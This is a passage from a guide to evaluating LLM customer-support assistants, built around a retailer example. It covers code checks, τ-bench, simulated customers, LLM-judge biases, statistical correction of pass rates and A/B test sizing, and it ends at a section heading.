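A code assertion is a rule that a program can test. To check delivery dates, the program extracts the date from the reply and compares it with the order record. This catches a wrong "Thursday" that would barely change a ROUGE or BERTScore result. But if the record says Tuesday, "Your parcel will not arrive on Tuesday" passes because it contains the right day. Assertions can also reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits. Anthropic reports that the model scored 95% after researchers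 fixed the grading and other faults and put it in a less restrictive harness.

Comparison with a known answer suits tasks with a fixed set of outputs. The support lead labels 200 stored messages, the assistant sorts the same messages into categories, and a program compares the results. Accuracy is a poor summary if some categories are rare. If ten of the messages are safety complaints, an assistant that flags none of the messages is still 95% accurate at detecting them. *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, on the engineer Eugene Yan's site, therefore recommends reporting at least precision and recall. If the assistant flags 12 messages and eight are real safety complaints, recall is 8/10 and precision is 8/12. Yan cites the company Voiceflow, which used this type of test and found a 10% drop in performance when it moved to a newer version of GPT-3.5. But the comparison covers only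 the label, so it would miss the error if the assistant correctly flagged a complaint about overheating headphones and then advised the customer to charge them overnight.

The best evidence of what an assistant did is usually what changed in the database, because the assistant can write that it has made a refund when no refund exists. In *τ-bench*, a public benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an assistant handles retail or airline customers, and a program then compares the database with the state it should be in. The retailer can do the same with a copy of its order system, which it has to reset before each case so that one test's refunds don't affect the next.

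An assistant that does nothing can pass this check when the correct action is to refuse, because the database should not change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing assistant passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure at 5 of 115 tasks. It also confirms that the check catches a single wrong entry in an otherwise correct run.

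Any team can run a do-nothing assistant through its own test in a few minutes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark for assistants that use tools, reports that a do-nothing assistant passed none of its 397 tasks. If the retailer's do-nothing assistant passes the refusal cases, the team should add a check that the reply explains the refusal.

### Simulated customers

In a refund dispute, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so teams often have another language model play the customer. They give it a goal and some facts, for example that the customer bought two pairs of headphones and wants to return one, and let it talk to the assistant until the conversation ends.

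Simulated customers tend to make a test too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The assistant, running on GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, passing 77.8% with the easiest.

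Differences between the simulated and human transcripts may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, whereas a person might write only that she needs help with a return. If the retailer's assistant never asks which of two orders a customer means, a simulator that always gives the order number will not expose the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to act more like a person lowered its overall similarity to human customers from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

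The people in the study also often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of them may have been wrong, since a customer can easily believe a false claim that a refund has gone through. But the check cannot detect that a refund took twelve messages and three repeated questions.

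Changing the model that simulates the customer can change the result as much as changing the assistant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the assistant and measured success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% on the retail tasks, depending on which of four models played the customer. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With American participants, the assistant succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, a little below the simulated average of 50%.

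Although the averages were similar, the simulation made large errors in both directions. On the three tasks that the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On three tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded with 39.0%. The first difference is partly an artefact, because tasks chosen because they failed five times will include some that failed by chance. The assistant also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a gap that a test with one simulated customer would not have revealed.

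The people in both studies were playing a role, so real customers who want their money back may behave differently from these participants. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulators follow their instructions, but a simulator can do so and still behave unlike any real customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the same assistant still performs best.

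### Real, expert-written and model-generated cases

A team can use the pass rate on a random sample of real conversations to estimate the pass rate on all conversations from that period. No other source of test cases allows this. Real conversations also include misspellings, changes of mind and questions nobody expected. However, they contain personal data, which the team has to remove, and a new product has no real conversations to sample.

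Expert-written cases can cover events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The support lead might write 20 messages about overheating batteries, including some that mention the heat only in passing. If the assistant passes 19, the team has good evidence that it recognises most of the dangers she thought of. The 95% pass rate does not estimate how often the assistant will handle real safety complaints correctly, because she chose the cases for their difficulty.

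Models can generate test cases with little effort, but a general request for test questions produces repetitive ones. *AI Evals* recommends first listing the ways in which customers differ, such as their issue, their mood and whether they have written before. The model then turns each combination into a message. Six issues, three moods and two histories give 36 combinations, which cover these differences more evenly than 36 messages generated without the list would. The variety still depends on what the team lists. *AI Evals* also warns that generated cases cannot show how common a failure is, and that they are least reliable for dialects, specialised documents and groups of users that models represent badly.

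A single pass rate over all three kinds of case is therefore hard to interpret. The retailer should report the pass rate for the random real cases separately and use the others to look for particular failures.

### Weighting by frequency and by cost

With $p_k$ as the pass rate on questions of kind $k$ and $w_k$ as their share of real conversations, the pass rate weighted by frequency is

$$\sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

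This treats all errors as equally bad. If an error of kind $k$ costs the company $c_k$, the expected cost of errors per conversation is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(1-p_k)\,c_k$$

Suppose 80% of conversations are delivery questions and 20% are refund disputes. A wrong delivery answer costs $2, mostly for handling a second contact from the customer, and a mishandled refund costs $40.

| | Delivery questions | Refund disputes | Weighted pass rate | Cost of errors per 100 conversations |
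|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | $248 |
| Version B | 92% | 80% | 89.6% | $173 |

Version A has the higher pass rate, but its errors cost 43% more than version B's. The dollar figures are guesses, so the team should check whether other plausible figures would change which version is cheaper. Few would here, because B is cheaper whenever a refund error costs more than 1.2 times as much as a delivery error.

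*AI Evals* discourages complicated weighted scores, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 in such a score doesn't show what improved for users. It suggests separate pass rates for failures that should block a release and failures that the team can tolerate. Separate rates suit a release decision with fixed requirements, but the cost calculation is more useful for choosing between two versions that both meet them.

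### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

The engineer now tests a new system prompt. She runs the old and the new version on the same 200 cases, with the same model, help pages and order records:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 160 | 8 |
| Old prompt fails | 18 | 14 |

The pass rate rises from 84% to 89%. Both versions had the same result on 174 cases, so only the other 26 help show which version is better. The new prompt fixed 18 of those and broke 8.

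If the prompts were equally good, each of these 26 cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=18}^{26}\binom{26}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.08$$

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. A p-value of 0.08 means that equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The improvement is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

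The case-by-case margin of error that Miller recommends is 4.9 points for the same results, which would barely exclude a gain of zero. The two methods disagree because the margin relies on an approximation that is not very reliable with only 26 informative cases. This disagreement should matter little to the engineer. The new prompt is probably better, but the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points. If a test twice as large gave the same proportions, with 36 cases fixed and 16 broken, the p-value would be below 0.01.

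Running the old prompt twice would show how many of the 26 changes could be due to the model's randomness. She should also read the eight broken cases. If they are all refund disputes, or one is a safety complaint, the new prompt is not ready, whatever the p-value.

Small tests can still detect large effects. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases from real failures, on the grounds that early changes often make a big difference. With 30 cases, a change that fixes six and breaks none has a p-value of 0.03, but if it also breaks two, the p-value rises to 0.29.

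### A general improvement that did harm

In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested the effect of adding general advice that prompts often include, such as to be helpful and clear. The tests used two small models and three kinds of task, with 30 cases for each task. The tasks were extracting data from text in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals.

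When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5's passes rose from 4 to 22 on extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on cited answers. The same rules raised the other model, Llama 3, from 19 to 22 passes on cited answers. With a longer system prompt, Qwen 2.5 had 30 passes on extraction but only 16 on cited answers. Its total over all three tasks rose from 50 to 65 out of 90, so a team that looked only at the total would have adopted the prompt despite ten fewer passes on cited answers.

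Commey gives no paired test, but the exact p-value for the fall from 26 to 9 is below 0.001 however the individual results were paired, so the fall is too large to be chance. The study is limited because both models are small, templates produced many of the cases, and one person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks. The check on cited answers looks only for citation marks and expected words, not for whether the document supports the answer. The study shows that a harmless-looking change can seriously worsen performance on one task, but not how often this happens with the larger models that most products use.

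### How a test set loses its value

Each time the engineer uses the 200 cases to choose a prompt, she fits the prompt a little more closely to those cases. Suppose she tries 20 equally good prompts, and any two of them differ on about 26 cases, as in the comparison above. The best will score roughly three points above their average by luck. This is overfitting, and it is why she holds 100 cases back. If the winning prompt's advantage disappears on the reserve, it was probably luck. She can use the reserve this way only a few times before she starts to overfit to it too.

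Graders' standards can also change as they see more outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift, as Lee and Kahng (2026) note in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. After 60 replies, the support lead may decide that sending a customer to a human agent without explanation is a failure. She has learned something about what customers need, but if she applies the new standard only to the remaining replies, the assistant will seem to get worse halfway through the sample. She has to grade the first 60 again to make the scores comparable.

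The way the assistant is used also changes. The retailer may start selling phones, customers may discover that the assistant can cancel orders, or a new returns policy may make 30 of the stored answers wrong. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing about 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and after any major change or incident. As the team adds difficult new cases, the pass rate may fall even if the assistant is no worse. To separate the effect of harder cases from a change in the assistant, the engineer can run last quarter's version of the assistant on the new test set.

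A test that the assistant always passes can show a later decline in performance, but it can't show improvement. Anthropic therefore keeps two kinds of test set. A regression set contains old tasks and should have a pass rate close to 100%, while a harder set should start with a low pass rate. Tasks move from the harder set to the regression set once the assistant passes them reliably.

### What teams do in practice

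Many teams do much less than this. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed or pilot systems that use language models for multi-step tasks. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with expert labels, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

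The researchers also surveyed practitioners, and 74% of those with deployed systems said they relied on human checks. The next most common methods were language-model judges (52%) and rule-based checks (42%), and respondents could choose more than one. The survey covered 86 deployed systems, but only 31 respondents answered this question. A random sample of that size would give the 74% a margin of error of about 15 points, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited respondents largely through events and professional networks. The 74% also includes people who approve the system's outputs in daily use, which protects customers but doesn't give engineers a test they can repeat.

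Practical difficulties explain some of this. Two of the interviewed teams needed months to collect and label their data. Another team adapts its product so much for each client that no shared test set would fit. In insurance, the real result of a decision may not be known until long after the system makes it.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked what the team should do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support an answer. Nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score. A tester told another team that its chatbot sounded patronising, but not whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies.

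This was a small sample of people describing their own work, so 17 of 19 is not an estimate for the industry. The interviews are better evidence about causes. Failures were hard to trace to one component, and some results were too vague to act on. The researchers suggest planning in advance how to detect each likely failure and what to adjust, keeping a record of what worked, and changing one thing at a time. Error analysis helps with vague results because an engineer can see where to look from "gives the wrong delivery date" but not from a score of 0.5.

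The researchers also defend the informal "vibe checks" that 12 of the 19 described, in which a developer tries out the system and forms an impression. They see these checks as necessary because the quality of such systems is hard to define, and they want to support the practice rather than replace it with metrics. Vibe checks are a reasonable way to discover what to test, and the support lead's free notes are a disciplined version of them. They are much less useful for deciding whether a prompt that fixed 18 cases and broke 8 is an improvement, because a person who tries a dozen questions would see only one or two of the cases that changed.

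The five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed also had mostly informal test sets, and early users kept finding failures that the developers had not foreseen. Lee and Kahng built a tool that suggests difficult inputs, has the developer explain each failure, and adds the results to a test set while the developer revises the prompt. In a laboratory study, 16 people wrote more specific prompts and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. The participants were not running a live product, so the study does not show whether the larger test sets would have caught more of the failures customers meet.

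## Grading by people and by language-model judges

Code can check a delivery date against the order record, but it can't check whether a reply acknowledges an angry customer's complaint. The retailer can have its support lead grade the reply, or it can use a language-model judge, a model instructed to grade another system's output. Both make mistakes, and the team can't interpret a pass rate without knowing roughly how many and of what kind.

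### How people grade

The support lead starts with a rubric, which describes each criterion and gives examples of replies that pass and fail. She and a colleague then grade the same replies without knowing each other's grades or which version of the assistant wrote each reply. Afterwards they discuss the replies they disagreed on and reword the rubric if it caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, a third person decides.

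Researchers often average the grades given by several people. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used 1,200 news summaries that three experts had each scored from one to five, and treated each summary's average as its correct score. Averaging suits matters of degree such as fluency, but it makes little sense when graders are checking a fact such as a refund period, which is either right or wrong.

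*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a larger operation at Meta. A human reviewer and a language-model judge grade each sampled conversation independently. The reviewer never sees the judge's verdict, because it might sway the grade. If the two agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both grades and the judge's reasoning, and decides. The best graders audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them.

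### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the support lead and her colleague check 200 replies for a dismissive tone:

| | Colleague passes | Colleague fails |
|---|---|---|
| Support lead passes | 182 | 8 |
| Support lead fails | 8 | 2 |

The two graders agree on 184 of the 200 replies, or 92%, but most of that agreement comes from replies that nobody would call dismissive. Each grader failed ten replies, and only two of those were failed by both.

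Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each grader passes 95% of the replies. If they did so at random, both would pass a reply 90.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.25% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is therefore $(0.92 - 0.905)/0.095$, or 0.16, which is barely better than chance. If each had failed half of the replies, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

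A high kappa doesn't prove that the grades are right, since both graders may believe a false claim that a refund has gone through. Luo and Gao also point out that agreement can fall while grading improves, because reviewers who used to give nearly every conversation the same grade disagree more often when they start noticing the exceptions.

### From a reply to a verdict

Shen and colleagues estimated that people took about ten hours to grade 100 summaries, while a language model took about two minutes and cost around $2. This difference explains why so many teams use language-model judges.

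The software sends the judge a prompt with the criterion, the customer's message, the reply and any evidence the judge needs, such as the order record. Without the order record, the judge cannot check whether "Tuesday" is correct. The prompt can also include a few graded examples. The judge usually writes a short explanation followed by a verdict, which a program extracts. The explanation can be wrong. In the study by Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes lowered a summary's fluency score because the summary left out important details, which is unrelated to fluency.

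A judge can give a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a preference between two replies. Scores from a language model depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so an average of 3.8 has no fixed meaning. When Shen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give a reason and then a score from one to five, its scores were well below the experts'. When it chose from five described grades instead, its scores were higher and mostly closer to theirs, but the first method was slightly better at identifying the stronger of two systems.

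Pairwise grading can detect differences between two replies that would both pass. It suits the buyer who is comparing two assistants, but the manager can't tell from a 60% win rate whether either assistant is good enough. Pass-or-fail grading is the most useful format for her because she can compare the pass rate with a threshold, if she corrects for the judge's errors.

### Order, length and preference for its own text

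Early language-model judges often preferred an answer because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven judges pairs of answers, changed something that should not matter, such as their order, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for the five from 2026.

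Some other recent models do worse. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with expert preferences. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 was 8 percentage points from an even split, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points from it. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still be badly biased. Asking in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes most of the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

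Language-model judges no longer reliably prefer long answers, so a team has to test its own judge for length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalized good answers that had been padded, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

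Emotional tone and citations still influence the newest language-model judges. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear, and that a judge may be right to treat their invented citations as unreliable.

Judges may also favour text that they wrote. Commey lists an effect of 10 to 25% from older research, but newer results don't support a single figure. *Judging the Judges* found that preferences varied and did not always favour the judge's own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that they tended to score their own outputs higher. This is not always an error, since the judge's own text may be better. The retailer can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different vendor and hiding which model wrote each reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*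 (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict in either direction.

Typed decision models are now available as cheaper judges. They give a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. But all eight typed decision models they tested were biased by the order of the answers and by emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

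### Judging good work

In 2023, language-model judges were least reliable at telling similar systems apart and at scoring good ones, which are the tasks product teams now most need them for. Shen and colleagues tested judges on 12 summarising systems. ChatGPT agreed with the experts about which system was better in about 58 of the 66 possible pairs, but in only 7 of the 11 closest pairs. Its scores for factual consistency and fluency also matched the experts' less well for better systems, as did GPT-4's scores for relevance. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because if nearly all of a system's summaries deserve top marks, there is little variation for a judge's scores to match.

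Judges have improved greatly since then, at least where one answer is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions of this kind, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Many judges are still less stable on hard cases. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench. These tests don't show whether today's judges can rank several good replies to an upset customer.

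A good result on one benchmark is also a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with experts was 79 to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figures also leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes them.

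### Correcting a pass rate

A pass-or-fail judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity $c$ is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true pass rate is $t$, the judge passes $s$ of the good replies and wrongly passes $1-c$ of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = t\,s + (1-t)(1-c)$$

Solving for $t$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. It comes from medical testing:

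$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and passes 80% of replies. The true pass rate is then $0.75/0.85$, or about 88%. Of 1,000 replies, 882 are good and 118 are bad. The judge passes 794 of the good replies and 6 of the bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

The assistant meets a release threshold of 85% but would fail it on the uncorrected figure. This judge would give even a perfect assistant only 90%. It overrates very bad systems, and would give 5% to an assistant that never gives a good reply. The two errors cancel out when the true pass rate is one third.

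The denominator, $s + c - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. As J approaches 0, dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

### The margin of error with an imperfect judge

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that both a person and the judge have graded. This adds two terms to the standard error. If the judge grades $n$ replies, and the human-graded set contains $m_g$ good and $m_b$ bad replies,

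$$SE = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{t^2\,s(1-s)}{m_g} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_b}}$$

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 replies, and the support lead and the judge both grade another 200 chosen at random, of which 176 are good and 24 bad. The 95% margins are as follows:

| Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 1.8 points, around the wrong value |
| Judge's pass rate, corrected | 5.2 points |
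| Support lead's 200 grades alone | 4.5 points |
| Both combined | 3.4 points |

In this case, the 2,000 extra verdicts with the standard correction give a less precise answer than the 200 human grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score can't beat human grading at any true pass rate unless both are above about 0.85. If the true pass rate is 90%, both must be above about 0.93. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

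The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the most dependable of those he compared. It starts with the human pass rate on the 200 replies and adjusts it:

$$\hat{t} = h + \lambda\,(p_{2000} - p_{200})$$

$h$ is the human pass rate, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets. If the judge passes a smaller share of the 200 replies than of the 2,000, the 200 probably contain a slightly smaller share of good replies, so the estimate goes up. The weight $\lambda$ is about 0.5 in this example and falls to zero for a useless judge, which leaves only the human grades. This method requires the 200 replies to be a random sample of the same traffic, whereas Lee and colleagues show that the standard correction remains valid when the graded set has a different share of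 good replies, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

The engineer wants to know whether her new prompt improved the assistant, so she cares about the difference between two pass rates. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) shows when the judge's errors cancel out in that difference, as part of a rule for releasing changes without an A/B test.

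If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$p_{new} - p_{old} = (s + c - 1)(t_{new} - t_{old})$$

The judge only shrinks the difference. With a J of 0.85, a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7, and the better version still wins. If the error rates differ, two more terms appear:

$$p_{new} - p_{old} = (s_{old} + c_{old} - 1)(t_{new} - t_{old}) + (s_{new} - s_{old})\,t_{new} - (c_{new} - c_{old})(1 - t_{new})$$

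In Schultzberg's example, the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Good replies passed, as a share of all replies | 56.70% | 56.55% |
| Bad replies passed, as a share of all replies | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

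A true gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25. Grading more replies would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. Such a reversal could easily happen if the new prompt makes replies warmer and the judge gives emotional language lower scores, or if the retailer switches to a model whose style the judge scores lower.

Fiedler found a larger reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, because the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

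To check for such a difference, the engineer needs human grades for replies from both versions. To measure the difference to within three points, she needs roughly 770 good replies per version if the sensitivity is about 0.90 for each. With a test of 200 cases, it is simpler for the support lead to grade all 400 replies herself, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

Large observed gaps are more reliable than small ones. Schultzberg proves that unequal errors can shift the observed difference by no more than the larger of the two differences in error rates. If the engineer is confident that neither difference in error rates exceeds three points, an observed gain of 10 points means a true gain of at least 8.2, before accounting for sampling error. Under the same assumption, an observed loss of 0.25 points could mean a true change between a loss of 3.8 and a gain of 3.2.

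### Conversations that depend on a company's documents

A judge for one retailer needs one set of policies, but Luo and Gao had to evaluate assistants for many businesses, each with its own catalogue, prices and procedures. No single answer key would work, because "We ship to that address in three days" may be true for one shop and invented for another. A judge also has to read several messages to notice some failures, such as asking again for an order number.

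Their system therefore grades whole conversations with many small judges. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant followed the shop's procedure, and all take their evidence from the same store of documents. Fixed rules then combine the answers. If a conversation fails, the rules separate mistakes by the assistant from gaps in the information the business supplied, because different people have to fix them.

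The individual judges had looked acceptable, and the system had been helping human reviewers for over a year, before anyone compared its combined verdicts on live conversations with audited human grades. For mistakes by the assistant, its J was −0.022, no better than chance. After repeated audits and revisions, its J was 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers who had the judges' help. For missing business information, the judges' J rose from 0.299 to 0.686, above the assisted reviewers' 0.553. One possible reason is that software is good at checking long documents systematically.

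Combining human reviewers with language-model judges gave the best results. When grading whether one assistant had completed the customer's task, the judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error for these figures. They also changed the guidelines, the judges and the reviewers' training at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped most.

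### How much human grading a claim needs

200 human grades are not quite enough for the manager's release decision. The combined estimate of 88% has a margin of 3.4 points, so its lower end is just below the 85% threshold. With 400 grades, the margin falls to 2.5 points and the assistant passes. The support lead should not use the same replies to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge's measured error rates would then be too low.

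A judge used as a hard gate has to be tested on more bad replies than a random sample provides. If the judge catches 23 of the 24 bad replies among the 200, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 80% to 99%. That uncertainty hardly affects the overall pass rate, but at the low end the judge would miss one invented refund policy in five, which would make it a poor safeguard. The team can't add replies that the judge has already failed, because it would appear to catch every one. The support lead has to find or write more bad replies without using the judge.

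These estimates also go out of date. Luo and Gao recommend measuring a judge's errors again after any change to the product, its users, the grading guidelines, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. If the retailer starts selling phones, the support lead has to grade a new sample before the manager can rely on the judge's pass rate again.

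## Measuring the live system: experiments, user feedback and monitoring

The support lead or a judge can grade the assistant's replies, but those grades don't show whether a customer got her headphones replaced, gave up, or phoned the next day. The retailer needs to measure such outcomes in the live system, and it needs an experiment to learn whether a change to the assistant caused a change in them.

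### How an A/B test runs

The engineer's new prompt fixed 18 of the 200 stored cases and broke 8, and she wants to know whether it helps customers. Her software randomly assigns each customer to the old prompt or the new one and keeps them on that version throughout the test. If it assigned each conversation separately, a customer who got a bad answer from one version might write again and get the other, and nobody could tell which version had caused the second contact.

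Before the test starts, the team chooses one main outcome, the smallest change worth detecting, the number of customers and the end date. The main outcome is the share of customers who don't contact the retailer again about the same problem within seven days. The team also chooses guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse, such as the number of wrong refunds.

The end date matters because results fluctuate. If the team checks every day for two weeks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will find a "significant" difference between two identical prompts about one time in five. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) cites a method by Johari and colleagues that allows continuous checking. Without such a method, the team should stop early only if a guardrail shows serious harm.

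Companies usually release a new version in stages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced its support assistant. The company first ran the new system on copies of real requests while customers still got the old system's replies. This stage is safe, but it can't show how customers would have responded to the new replies. Airbnb then made a small live release with an immediate fallback, and later expanded it by region and language. Human reviewers also examined 1,173 conversations before the wider release. One development version passed the checks on correctness but failed an internal risk check.

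### How many customers the test needs

Let $p_1$ be the current resolution rate and $p_2$ the rate that the team wants to be able to detect. For a test at the usual 0.05 threshold with an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

customers. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Suppose the old prompt resolves 65% of problems, and 1,000 new customers write each day:

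| Change to detect | Customers per version | Days to enrol them |
|---|---|---|
| 65% to 70% | 1,370 | 3 |
| 65% to 67% | 8,800 | 18 |
| 65% to 66% | 35,400 | 71 |

The team decides that a two-point improvement would be worth having. It rounds 18 days up to three full weeks, since weekend customers may differ from weekday ones, then waits another seven days for any second contacts from the last customers.

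These figures assume an even split. If only 5% of customers get the new prompt, detecting the same two-point difference takes about three months. A 5% stage is therefore good for catching severe failures but poor for measuring modest gains. Airbnb's 5% stage had 1,328 customers on the old system and 1,346 on the new one. The share who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. With more customers, the estimated gain was smaller but less uncertain.

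Measuring effects on sales can take far more people. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retail platform, one of which tested machine-written product descriptions on 4.8 million consumers.

### Why the evidence is direct, and what it misses

Random assignment makes the two groups of customers alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If someone corrects the help pages halfway through the test, the correction reaches both groups. A difference in resolution larger than chance would produce must then come from the prompt, which is the engineer's change claim. A stored test set can't give such direct evidence because no customers react to the system's answers, for example by losing patience.

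A comparison between groups measures only the combined effect of their differences. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared a new support agent with an older scripted bot at the company T-Tech. The agent had its own documents and tools, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of its newly trained model.

Some harm occurs after the test has ended. For example, if the assistant misstates the warranty period, the customer may find out eight months later. Failures that occur once in 100,000 conversations will also probably not occur in a test of this size.

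An overall average can hide worse results for a small group. If 2% of the 17,600 customers write in Portuguese, each version serves only 176 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between versions is 10 points. The new prompt could therefore do considerably worse for these customers without anyone noticing.

The calculation also assumes that the version one customer gets doesn't affect other customers. If the new prompt sends twice as many people to staff, the queue grows for both groups, so comparing them misses much of the damage. The retailer could instead give every customer the same prompt and alternate the two by day, but it would then be comparing a few dozen days rather than thousands of customers.

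### How each outcome can mislead

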